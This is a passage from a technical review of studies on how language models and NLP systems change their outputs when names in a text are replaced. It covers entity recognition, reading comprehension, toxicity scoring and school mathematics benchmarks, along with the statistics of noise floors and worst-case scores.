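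Agarwal and colleagues also tried replacing the names of people, places and organisations together. BERT's score across all types of name fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and to 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. The words-only system's score fell from 91.2 to 80.7 and 73.6 respectively.

In many of its errors, that system missed obvious clues. It labelled the Vietnamese newspaper Tien Phong as a person, although the words just before the name were "the Italian newspaper". Some of the swaps were awkward, such as one that replaced Japan with the Indian city of Dhanbad as the defending Asian Cup champion. But a reader who had never heard of Tien Phong could still tell from the word "newspaper" that it was probably a newspaper.

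A year later, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, found a much larger drop. They replaced names of many types, from people to products, with real names from the public database Wikidata. The best of their six recognizers, based on RoBERTa, fell from 92.4 to 63.4. When they left the names alone and changed other words in the sentences, it fell only to 87.2. They concluded that recognizers tend to memorize names and use the surrounding text too little.

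However, Lin and colleagues chose hard substitutes. They assembled people's names at random from lists of first, middle and last names, but for other types they kept only names that the tested systems got wrong when shown the name alone. The drop of 29 points is therefore better evidence of how the systems handle difficult names than of how they handle new names in general.

Large language models have also had trouble recognizing unusual names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something that isn't a person, such as Albanir (Albania) and Versache (Versace). The models missed between 13% and 41% of these names, and GPT-5 missed 28%. With popular American first names, 11 of the 12 missed less than 4%.

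The short texts in this test were deliberately ambiguous. One mentions finding "traces of Adomite at the work site", which sounds like a mineral, though Adomite is a real surname. Pham and colleagues also asked volunteers to classify some of the names that the models often got wrong, and the volunteers recognized only about two thirds of them as people. A careful human reader might therefore make some of the same errors as the models.

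### Reading comprehension

In the reading comprehension tests below, the system answers a question by picking out words from a given passage. The longer version of *What's in a Name?* tested a BERT model on SQuAD, a standard collection of such questions based on Wikipedia articles. The model's F-score was 82.0 with the original names and 81.9 with new ones. The researchers called it "completely robust", which surprised them given the results for the other tasks.

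This test was milder than the others, with 10 names per text instead of 50. The researchers also don't say whether 81.9 is the worst case or an average. If it is an average, it isn't comparable with the worst-case scores for grammar correction and coreference resolution.

Yan and colleagues found that new names sometimes lowered accuracy far more. In five collections of questions, they replaced the name that was the correct answer. They made five renamed copies of each collection's test and averaged the results. The table covers questions whose answer was a person, with substitutes from official lists of American names, and gives the percentage that BERT answered exactly right.

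| Collection | Original names | New names | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 81.7 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions | 69.3 | 68.0 | 1.3 |
| HotpotQA | 63.1 | 60.8 | 2.3 |
| SearchQA | 69.7 | 54.6 | 15.1 |
| TriviaQA | 73.6 | 54.6 | 19.0 |

Renaming countries, states and cities lowered scores more than renaming people did. When the answer was a place, BERT lost 5 points on Natural Questions, 12 on HotpotQA and 36 on TriviaQA (from 76.4 to 40.1). Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too few different place names to learn to handle new ones. The TriviaQA training set contains about 54,000 names of people but only 12,000 names of places.

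The two studies replaced different names. *What's in a Name?* replaced the name of a person mentioned in the question, such as someone whose birthplace it asks for. The system can use that name to find the right part of the passage, and any name will do if it is the same in the question and the passage. Yan and colleagues replaced the answer. The system then has to recognize the new name as the kind of thing the question asks for and choose it over the other names in the passage, so it makes sense that unfamiliar names would cause more trouble there.

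But this can't explain most of the difference. On SQuAD, the only collection both studies used, Yan and colleagues also found a loss of only about one point for people's names. The large losses appear only on SearchQA and TriviaQA, so the collection of questions seems to matter more than which name the researchers replaced.

Yan and colleagues attribute this to how the collections were built. For SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, paid workers marked the answer in a passage, so the passage usually contains the evidence for it. For SearchQA and TriviaQA, a program matched existing questions with web pages that contain the answer, whether or not the pages support it. A model trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA can't always learn to find answers by reading. It may instead learn to guess Jack Higgins whenever his name appears in the passage and the question asks for an author.

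The experiments used three kinds of substitute name to separate the possible causes. Some were answers to other questions in the same test, which kept the names fairly familiar but prevented the model from using information it had learned about the original person or place. Others came from databases of real names and were mostly new to the model. The rest were random strings of letters. The results combine people, places and organisations.

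| Substitutes | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original names) | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| Answers to other questions | 78.7 | 59.0 |
| Names from databases | 78.8 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 25.4 |

On TriviaQA, BERT lost 14 points even when the substitutes were other answers from the same test, which suggests that it relied on facts about particular people and places. It lost another 9 points when the substitutes were unfamiliar names. On SQuAD, it lost only about 4 points even when the substitutes were random letters.

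Part of the loss on TriviaQA comes from the test rather than the model. For example, a web page may name an author without saying which books the author wrote. A reader who knows the author can still answer a question about one of the books, but not after the name changes, because the page itself has no evidence for the answer. In such cases the test breaks the rule that a swap must not affect the correct answer. Nobody checked each page for evidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from these cases.

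The large version of BERT lost about as much as the standard version, falling from 76.3 to 52.6 on TriviaQA when names from databases were swapped in. RoBERTa and SpanBERT, two variants of BERT, started higher and lost somewhat less.

The origin of the new name also affected scores here, though less than in some of the recognition tests. On TriviaQA questions about people, BERT scored 54.6 with American names, 56.1 with French ones, 51.9 with Indian ones, 48.8 with Arabic ones and 44.8 with Chinese ones.

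A third test shows that even models trained on SQuAD can be sensitive to names. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short passages with questions, each with blanks for two people's names. They filled the blanks with two names of the same gender, then swapped the names. The correct role stayed the same after the swap, but the models changed which role they chose in 7.3% to 15.7% of cases. For one version of RoBERTa, the figure rose to 34.6% when one of the names was Hillary.

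These results are compatible with the small losses in the other two tests on SQuAD, since gains and losses can cancel out in an average score. The passages by Shwartz and colleagues also required the model to choose between two people, and some models did poorly at this. The smaller version of RoBERTa answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly, so its answers may have been close to guesses and easily changed by a new name.

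Training data also mattered in this test. When Shwartz and colleagues fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa on Winogrande, a collection of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to, swapping the names changed 2.5% of its answers. When the same model was trained on SQuAD, 9.8% changed. They suspect that Winogrande helped because many of its names don't refer to anyone in particular.

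Recent large language models can still lose accuracy on reading tasks when the characters get new names. In the mock-politeness test in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, four of the five models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average. Qwen3.8-Max, one of the bigger models in the comparison, lost the most. The fifth model, which the researchers had trained for the task, kept its accuracy.

### Sentiment and toxicity scores

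Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced pronouns with celebrities' names in 1,000 comments from each of four sources: politicians' Facebook pages, other public figures' Facebook pages, Reddit, and the fitness site Fitocracy.

For an average comment, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, depending on the source. Sentiment is scored from −1 to 1 and toxicity from 0 to 1, so these ranges cover about 20% of the sentiment scale and 11% of the toxicity scale. By this measure, the sentiment model is a little less than twice as sensitive to names, although the researchers conclude that it is much more sensitive.

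The typical effect of a name was smaller than these ranges suggest. The standard deviation across names was about 0.02 for toxicity and 0.07 to 0.08 for sentiment. When names replaced pronouns in Reddit comments, some raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The names of politicians and actors tended to raise it more than those of musicians and athletes.

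Small shifts in score still changed many labels. The distance between the sets of comments labelled toxic before and after a swap ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the cut-off for calling a comment toxic. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. Names had the most influence on comments with few other signs of toxicity. But the distance was also large at high cut-offs, probably because few comments score that high, so a handful of changes makes a big difference to the set.

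The label comparison has a weakness, though, because it compares a comment containing a pronoun with the same comment containing a celebrity's name. Some labels may have changed because the comment now named someone, and would have changed the same way with any celebrity's name.

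## How much of the gap comes from trying many names and from chance?

The worst-case and best-case scores in *What's in a Name?* come from trying 50 names on each text and keeping the extremes. The more names a tester tries, the further apart the extremes get, even though the system hasn't changed. Many large language models also give different answers when run twice on exactly the same text.

### The effect of the budget

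Suppose each swap changes a system's output with probability p, independently of the other swaps. The output for a text then stays the same through all B swaps with probability (1 − p)^B. If p is 1%, the output stays the same for 99% of texts after one swap, 90% after ten, and only about 60% after 50. A tester who tried one name would therefore call the system very stable, even though at least one of 50 names would change the output for about two texts in five.

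The gap between the worst-case and best-case scores also grows as more names are tried. Suppose a corrector gets a sentence right with 90% of names. With one name, the worst and best versions of the sentence are the same. With ten names, the chance that at least one makes the corrector fail is 65%, and with 50 names it is 99.5%. With 50 names, the sentence will therefore almost always count as a failure in the worst-case set and a success in the best-case set, although the corrector's success rate across names is still 90%.

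This makes the stability figures hard to interpret. The BERT grammar corrector had a stability of 75% with people's names, but we can't tell from that how often a single swap changed its output, because the frequency depends on how the fragility is spread across the sentences.

Let pᵢ be the probability that a random new name changes the output for sentence i. The average flip rate is the average of the pᵢ, and the expected stability is the average of (1 − pᵢ)^B. Two facts about this expression put limits on the flip rate:

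- (1 − p)^B is never more than 1 − p, because each extra factor can only make the product smaller. Stability is therefore at most 1 minus the average flip rate. With a stability of 75%, the average flip rate can't exceed 25%. It reaches 25% if a quarter of the sentences change under every name and the rest never change.
- The curve (1 − p)^B is convex, so for a given average flip rate, stability is lowest when all the sentences are equally fragile. Hence 0.75 ≥ (1 − p)^50, where p is now the average flip rate, which gives p ≥ 1 − 0.75^(1/50), or about 0.6%.

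A direct count gives almost the same range. The corrector processed 16,400 rewritten sentences, and 82 of the 328 originals changed under at least one of the 50 names. The number of changes is therefore between 82 (0.5% of the rewritten sentences), if each of those originals changed under only one name, and 4,100 (25%), if each changed under all 50.

The same calculation for the other tests with a budget of 50 gives equally wide ranges.

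| Task and names replaced | Stability | Lowest possible average flip rate | Highest possible average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction, people | 75% | 0.6% | 25% |
| Grammar correction, countries | 63.4% | 0.9% | 36.6% |
| Coreference resolution, people | 12.86% | 4.0% | 87.1% |
| Paraphrase detection, companies | 86.8% | 0.3% | 13.2% |

A tester can narrow the range by reporting stability for more than one number of names. If all the sentences about people were equally fragile, the corrector's stability would have been 94% with 10 names and 32% with 200. If a quarter of them always changed and the rest never did, it would be 75% with any number of names. Better still, the tester can report the average flip rate, which can be calculated from the existing outputs. *What's in a Name?* doesn't report it.

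### Scores with random names

The ten copies of each test set with randomly chosen names involve no selection of extremes. On these copies, the grammar corrector's F-score averaged 49.96 (standard deviation 1.05), compared with 50.93 with the original names. Coreference resolution averaged 76.37 (standard deviation 1.04), compared with 76.47. The paraphrase detector did slightly better with random companies (85.53, standard deviation 0.54) than with the original ones (84.8).

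New names hardly changed the average scores. The corrector's original score is within one standard deviation of the random-name average, as expected if the original names were just another random draw. Its worst-case score, 36.51, is almost 13 standard deviations below that average, so putting random names into the essays would not produce it.

The average can stay this steady even when a quarter of the sentences can change, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out in a random set. Suppose that the name decides the result like a coin toss in 82 of 328 sentences and never matters in the others. The worst score counts all 82 as wrong and the best counts them all as right, so the gap between them is 25 points. In a random set, the number of coin tosses that come out right has a standard deviation of √(82 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.5 sentences, which is only 1.4% of 328.

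If only one name in 50 caused a failure in each of the 82 sentences, the standard deviation would be about 0.4 points. The actual figure was 1.05, which suggests that the average flip rate was well above its lower limit, but the comparison is rough because F0.5 counts individual corrections rather than whole sentences.

Different users need different figures. A school that runs thousands of essays through the corrector and cares about overall quality needs the random-name average. A researcher comparing two correctors also needs the standard deviation, since a one-point lead could come from the names that happened to be in the test set. A learner with a single essay needs the flip rate, the chance that a different name would have changed the result.

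The worst case matters most when somebody can choose the name. For example, a person trying to get an abusive comment past a toxicity filter can try 50 names and post the version that works. The worst case is also useful to developers, who want to find even rare failures.

### Systems that disagree with themselves

A fine-tuned classifier returns its most probable label, so it normally gives the same output for the same text. A large language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory its answers to the same prompt never vary.

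A model's answers to the same question often differ between runs, even at temperature 0. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on the same questions at that setting. They calculated a best score by taking the best of the ten runs for each question, and a worst score by taking the worst. *What's in a Name?* does something similar with its 50 names. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o had a best score of 88, a median of 69 and a worst score of 44. It gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions.

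That 44-point gap is twice as wide as the grammar corrector's, even though it came from a fifth as many tries and the input never changed. The models date from 2024, and college mathematics was among the least stable of the eight tasks. On a logic task, GPT-4o's scores ranged only from 99.6 to 100. Atil and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from methods that services use to save computing time, such as processing several users' requests together. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machines without such methods, its outputs were identical every time.

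A name-swap test on such a system will find changes even if the name has no effect. To interpret them, a tester has to know the *noise floor*, which is how often two runs on the same input give different results. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient, such as whether to admit them or prescribe an opioid. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing a word and compared every pair of runs. The main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 8.7% of comparisons.

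The floor varied a lot between decisions. It was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The second decision came without criteria, so part of its floor may come from the question being vague. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its vendor predicted it. With only 16 cases, these figures are rough, but they show that a tester can't assume a floor measured on one model or question applies to another.

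*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests its flip rates against an assumed noise level of 5% and also compares them with random word substitutions. For some of the models in *Instability Floors*, 5% would be several times too low. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, instead measures the noise by running 500 of its cases twice unchanged.

### Why a real difference can disappear in the noise

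Bellibatlu and colleagues show that subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate badly understates the effect of the name when the output is a yes-or-no decision.

Suppose the system says yes with probability a under the first name and b under the second, and let d = a − b. The tester runs the text once under each name. The two outputs differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse, so the expected flip rate is

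a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab.

Two runs under the first name differ with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs under the second with probability 2b(1 − b). The average of these two noise floors is

a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) = a + b − a² − b².

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves a² − 2ab + b², which is (a − b)², or d².

For example, if the system says yes with probability 0.6 for one name and 0.5 for the other, the flip rate between them is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%. The floors, which are the flip rates from running the same name twice, are 48% and 50%, an average of 49%. A ten-point difference in how often the system says yes thus raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor. In a system with no randomness, every probability is 0 or 1, so the floor is zero and any flip is a real effect of the name.

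Measuring the floor under only one of the names can hide the effect completely. In the example, the flip rate equals the second name's floor. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the flip rate is 46%, lower than the first name's floor of 48%, so the system's answer would seem to change less often when the name changes than when the input stays the same.

A flip rate no higher than the floor therefore doesn't show that names have no effect. The direction of the flips is a much better guide to whether there is a consistent difference. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and 1,000 texts, about 300 texts get a yes only under the first name and about 200 only under the second. If the name made no difference, the flips would split about evenly, and 300 to 200 would be more than four standard deviations from even. This comparison is called *McNemar's test*, and it needs only one run per name on each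 text.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 380 texts if they looked at direction, but about 39,000 if they compared the flip rate with the floor.

As with other signed measures, though, flips in opposite directions cancel out in McNemar's test, which is a serious limitation when testing robustness. To detect effects that differ in direction from text to text, the tester has to run each text many times under each name and estimate the probabilities for each text separately. In a large test, the excess of the flip rate over the two floors can also help, because it estimates the average of d², and squares don't cancel. An excess of four points would mean a typical shift of about 20 points in the probability of a yes.

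### Running and reporting a test

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running every version of a text several times in random order and reporting the flip rate for each kind of decision next to the noise floor for that kind. For large language models, the worst-case and best-case scores need a similar comparison. If a tester tries 50 names once each, the fair baseline is the worst and best of 50 runs with the original name.

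Setting the temperature to 0 can lower the floor but doesn't always remove it. In *Instability Floors*, it removed all disagreement for three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but a model on a commercial service still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. It can also change what the test measures. If a name moves the probability of a yes from 0.51 to 0.49, users of a system that samples its answers at random will hardly notice, but at temperature 0 the answer changes from yes to no every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. The test should use the same settings as the system people will use.

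Sharing a random seed also reduces noise. The seed fixes the random numbers that a model uses to pick its tokens, so two runs with the same seed draw the same numbers. In the simplest case, the system draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if it is below the probability of a yes. If that probability is 0.6 with one name and 0.5 with the other, the two runs differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. The flip rate drops from 50% with separate draws to 10%, all of which is due to the name.

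In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) proved that shared randomness lowers the variance of the difference between two scores whenever the scores tend to rise and fall together. In their experiments, it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%. They compared different models on the same text, but the argument also applies to one model tested with different names.

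The gains from sharing a seed can be much smaller in practice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that the flip rate with a shared seed was typically 89% of the rate with different seeds. Sharing a seed didn't lower the flip rate for models that wrote out long reasoning before answering, presumably because the two chains of reasoning soon diverge. Some services don't accept a seed.

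Comparing name swaps that share a seed with a noise floor from runs with different seeds can also mislead. In Young and Matthews's tests, Ministral 3 changed its opioid decision in 8.6% of name swaps with a shared seed, well below its noise floor of 16%. With different seeds, it changed its decision in 18.9% of swaps, slightly above the floor.

The baseline can also be a paraphrase instead of a rerun of the same text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. They conclude that the 14.9% is not evidence of a special sensitivity to gender. That seems right for a bias test, but in a robustness test, a system that reacts to names as much as to paraphrases is still reacting to something it should ignore.

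Yang and colleagues also found that the flip rate is a weaker measure than the answer probabilities, which some systems make available. The probabilities show shifts too small to change the answer.

Any report of extreme scores should state how many names were tried, which list they came from, and whether the same name could be drawn twice. It should also give the average score across random names and its standard deviation.

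These figures also need intervals that treat the texts and the names as samples. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recalls a warning from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who pointed out in 1973 that a result for particular nouns and verbs may not hold for nouns and verbs in general. The same goes for names. Suppose a tester puts N names into each of T texts and runs each version R times. The variance of the average score is then

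V(text)/T + V(name)/N + V(text × name)/(TN) + V(run)/(TNR).

The four terms reflect how much the texts differ in difficulty, how much the names differ overall, how much the effect of a name depends on the text, and how much identical runs vary. Adding runs shrinks only the last term, so treating every run as independent evidence makes the result look too certain. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated runs of the same question.

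*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) made 5,400 calls to a model in each test but used only 36 names, so it based its statistics on the names rather than the calls. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used a regression that gives each text and each name its own offset, then repeated the analysis leaving out one name at a time. No single name moved its main results by more than 0.02 standard deviations. It also planted differences of known size in some of the data to see whether the test would find them, which shows how large an effect a negative result can rule out. The test recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 but couldn't reliably detect a planted 0.05 or 0.10.

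A small number of texts limits what a test can show, however many runs it includes. Young and Matthews had six cases in one part of their study. Their test measures how often differences this large would arise if the sign of each case's difference were random. Six cases allow only 64 combinations of signs, so even if all six differences point the same way, the p-value can't be lower than 2/64, or about 0.03.

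## Do large language models change their answers when a person is renamed?

*Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning* (Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-T5-XL and GPT-J, both very small models by current standards. Each prompt contained five worked examples followed by a question. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model learns the task from the prompt without further training.

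They changed the names in the worked examples, in the question, or in both. In one prompt, a worked example was about a boy called Jason who gave away some lollipops, and the question was about a bakery and named nobody. Flan-T5 wrongly answered that the bakery sold 40 loaves in the afternoon. When the boy was called Douglas instead, the model correctly answered 10.

*What's in a Name?* picked the worst name separately for each text. Goodarzi and colleagues instead put the same name into every problem, measured accuracy, and repeated this for each of 200 names. A gap between two names therefore means a model was more accurate with one name than with the other across the whole test.

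The best of 200 names will score well partly by luck, so the researchers chose names on one set of questions and tested them on another. In the test, they ran each question with each of the ten best names and took the most common answer. The table gives Flan-T5-XL's accuracy on the second set, with the names changed in both the examples and the question.

| Task | Original names | Vote over the ten best names | Worst name |
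|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 12 | 95.5 | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| bAbI 14 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 76.6 |
| bAbI 16 | 53.3 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| CLUTRR | 53.0 | 54.6 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 11.3 | 10.1 |

The bAbI tasks use very simple artificial stories, CLUTRR has questions about how people in a story are related, and GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems.

The favourable names raised scores on all five tasks in the second set of questions. The largest gain was 8.0 points, on bAbI 16, where the best name had gained 8.2 points on the first set. The paper's other headline figure, a loss of 2.7 points on bAbI 12, comes from the first set, and the loss on the second set was 2.5 points. Unfavourable names were less consistent. The worst name for CLUTRR lowered the score by 7.6 points on the first set but had no effect on the second.

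Good names probably don't account for all of the 8 points. On bAbI 16, even the worst name scored 2.6 points higher than the original names, so using a single name throughout seems to have helped by itself. A vote can also raise accuracy by cancelling occasional mistakes, whichever names it uses. A comparison with ten random names would separate these effects. The best names also differed between tasks, so no single list of names would help on all of them.

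### School mathematics problems

The best-known test is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template was filled in 50 times, giving 50 test sets with one version of all 100 problems in each. The paper tested 25 models, from small open ones such as Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Every model except OpenAI's two o1 models generated its answers by always taking the most probable next token.

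When both names and numbers changed, Gemma2-9B's score differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Most models also scored lower on average than they did on the original 100 problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then changed names and numbers separately. The names included those of places, foods and currencies as well as people, so the test did not isolate the effect of renaming people. Changing names made scores vary less than changing numbers did. The original scores were near the centre of the scores with new names, but new numbers lowered the average. As with the grammar corrector in *What's in a Name?*, new names affected which problems a model got right much more than how many.

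Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models don't reason formally, and think they instead match each problem to similar ones in their training data and copy the steps. They call it "both striking and concerning" that scores vary at all when only names change, because they wouldn't expect this from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, though they had no schoolchildren's results to compare with.

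They also suspect that some GSM8K problems leaked into the models' training data, which would explain the higher scores on the originals. The names-only result is some evidence against this, because a model that recognized a leaked problem by its wording should do worse when the people and objects in it are replaced, and the average score hardly changed. But the model could still have memorized the numbers.

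### How much variation should there be?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post replying to Mirzadeh and colleagues, argues that the variation in scores is unsurprising. If a model has probability p of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(100p(1 − p)). For a model that solves 80% of problems, that is 4 points.

The table compares this formula with the spread that Mirzadeh and colleagues found when names and numbers both changed.

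| Model | Original score | Average of 50 sets | Standard deviation found | Standard deviation from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

All six models varied less than the formula allows. The gaps between the best and worst sets also grow with the number of sets. The highest and lowest of 50 random scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 13 or 14 points for Gemma2-9B. With ten sets, the gap would have been about 9 points.

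The formula overstates the expected spread because it treats all problems as equally hard. If the model solves problem t in a share pₜ of its versions, the variance of the score is the sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ) over the 100 problems. Problems that the model always solves or always fails add nothing to this sum, so a perfectly consistent model would get the same score on all 50 sets.

Gemma2-9B was inconsistent. If pₜ is its chance of solving a random version of problem t, its standard deviation of 3.0 means that pₜ(1 − pₜ) sums to about 9 over the 100 problems, an average of 0.09. Two random versions of a problem get different results with probability 2pₜ(1 − pₜ), which averages 18%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 7%. So the critics are right that a spread of this size is ordinary for a test of 100 problems, and Mirzadeh and colleagues are right that the models often solve one version of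 a problem and fail another.

ICLR Blogposts attributes much of this inconsistency to arithmetic errors. Models, like people, make more mistakes when they add larger numbers, even if they have correctly worked out what to add. This is a good explanation for the variation when numbers change, but it can't explain the smaller variation when only names change, because the sums are then identical. If a model that always takes the most probable token solves a problem about one person and fails the same problem about another, the new name is responsible, unless the difference is within the noise floor.

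### Did the average score really fall?

According to ICLR Blogposts, only four of the 25 models had significantly different scores on the original and changed problems. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the changed problems, and Llama3-8b did better.

Two of those four results are doubtful. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma-7b exactly the same score and standard deviation on the changed problems, and does the same for Llama3-8b. Two different models are very unlikely to match so closely, so the table may repeat one model's figures for the other.

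Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a different statistical test and found significant drops for most of the models they examined. They treated the score on the original problems as exact, so the only uncertainty was in the average of the 50 sets, which is very precise. The critics treated both scores as uncertain but ignored that the original and changed problems come from the same templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't significant under the critics' assumptions.

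A simple alternative is to check whether the score on the original set is unusual compared with the scores on the 50 changed sets. Gemma2-9B's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the changed sets, which would be rare by chance. Phi-3.5-mini's is 1.7 above, and GPT-4o's is almost exactly average. By this comparison, the drop is probably real for some models and absent in others.

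Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reached a similar conclusion in a more careful analysis. They reran 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and fitted this equation to each model's answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × changed + uₜ

Here p is the probability of a right answer, "changed" is 1 for a changed problem and 0 for an original, and uₜ is an offset for template t that accounts for some problems being harder than others. If b is zero, changing the names and numbers does not affect p.

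The effect was significant for eight of the 20 models: gemma-2b, gemma-7b-it, gemma-2-9b, phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Mathstral-7B-v0.1 and Meta-Llama-3-8B. At the usual 5% level, 20 tests would produce about one significant result by chance, so chance would not explain all eight. But Długosz and colleagues counted these eight before correcting for running 20 tests, so some of the weaker results may be false positives.

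They also found that the changed problems contain larger numbers than the originals. ICLR Blogposts had already reported this for one template, which allows only totals between 100 and 500 and so cannot produce the original problem, which has 62 toys in total. The critics estimate that smaller numbers would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all three sums correctly from 82.1% to 86.6%, a gain of 4.5 points, compared with the 5.9-point drop in the model's average. For Llama3-8B-instruct, smaller numbers would make less than one point of difference.

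To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in each problem, so each extra digit raises the total by about one. A problem with the numbers 20 and 12 gets 2.4, and one with 200 and 120 gets 4.4. When they included this total in the equation, four of the eight models no longer showed a significant effect. Larger numbers could therefore account for the effect in those four, though this doesn't prove that the effect was zero.

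When the researchers rewrote the solutions in the prompt's worked examples, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant effect under any of the four new formats. Phi-2 still did worse on changed problems when it explained its steps in ordinary language, but not when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that it mostly had trouble with the arithmetic. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

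This doesn't isolate the effect of new names, because the changed problems had new numbers too. But it does weaken the broad claim that the drop shows a general inability to reason.

### Newer models

In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems from GSM-Symbolic. When the model reasoned step by step, it solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the changed versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the changed version in five.

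If the changes made no difference, a split as uneven as 18 to five would have a probability of about 1%. But the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates, so a few difficult templates could have caused most of the failures. Only 2.3% of the pairs had different results, far fewer than the 18% estimated above for Gemma2-9B. These pairs again changed names and numbers together.

*GSM-Symbolic* is also well known for showing that scores fall when irrelevant remarks are added to a problem, such as a remark that some of the kiwis were smaller than average. A solver could reasonably read some of these remarks as instructions to leave out the items they describe. When the remark is clearly irrelevant, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lose at most about two points. Adding a remark is a different kind of change from renaming a person, so these results don't show what happens when only the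 names change.

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only names on newer models. They used 248 school mathematics problems in nine languages, from English and Chinese to Igbo and Twi, with five versions of each problem. Native speakers supplied names that suited each language, such as Zainabu in place of Carla in Swahili. They report that changing only the names "does not necessarily hurt performance".

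They give more detailed results for problems with new names and an added irrelevant sentence. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, averaged over the nine languages.

| Model | Original problems | New names and an irrelevant sentence | New numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4 | 83.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 76.5 |
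| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 80.2 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6 | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58.9 | 55.0 | 55.6 |

Even with the extra sentence, the models lost only 1.8 to 4.7 points. Most of them lost more when only the numbers changed, and GPT-4.1 lost almost 14 points. GPT-5 did slightly better with the new names and extra sentence in Swahili (92.4, up from 90.7) and Amharic (74.0, up from 71.8). This fits *GSM-Symbolic*, where names had little effect on the average.

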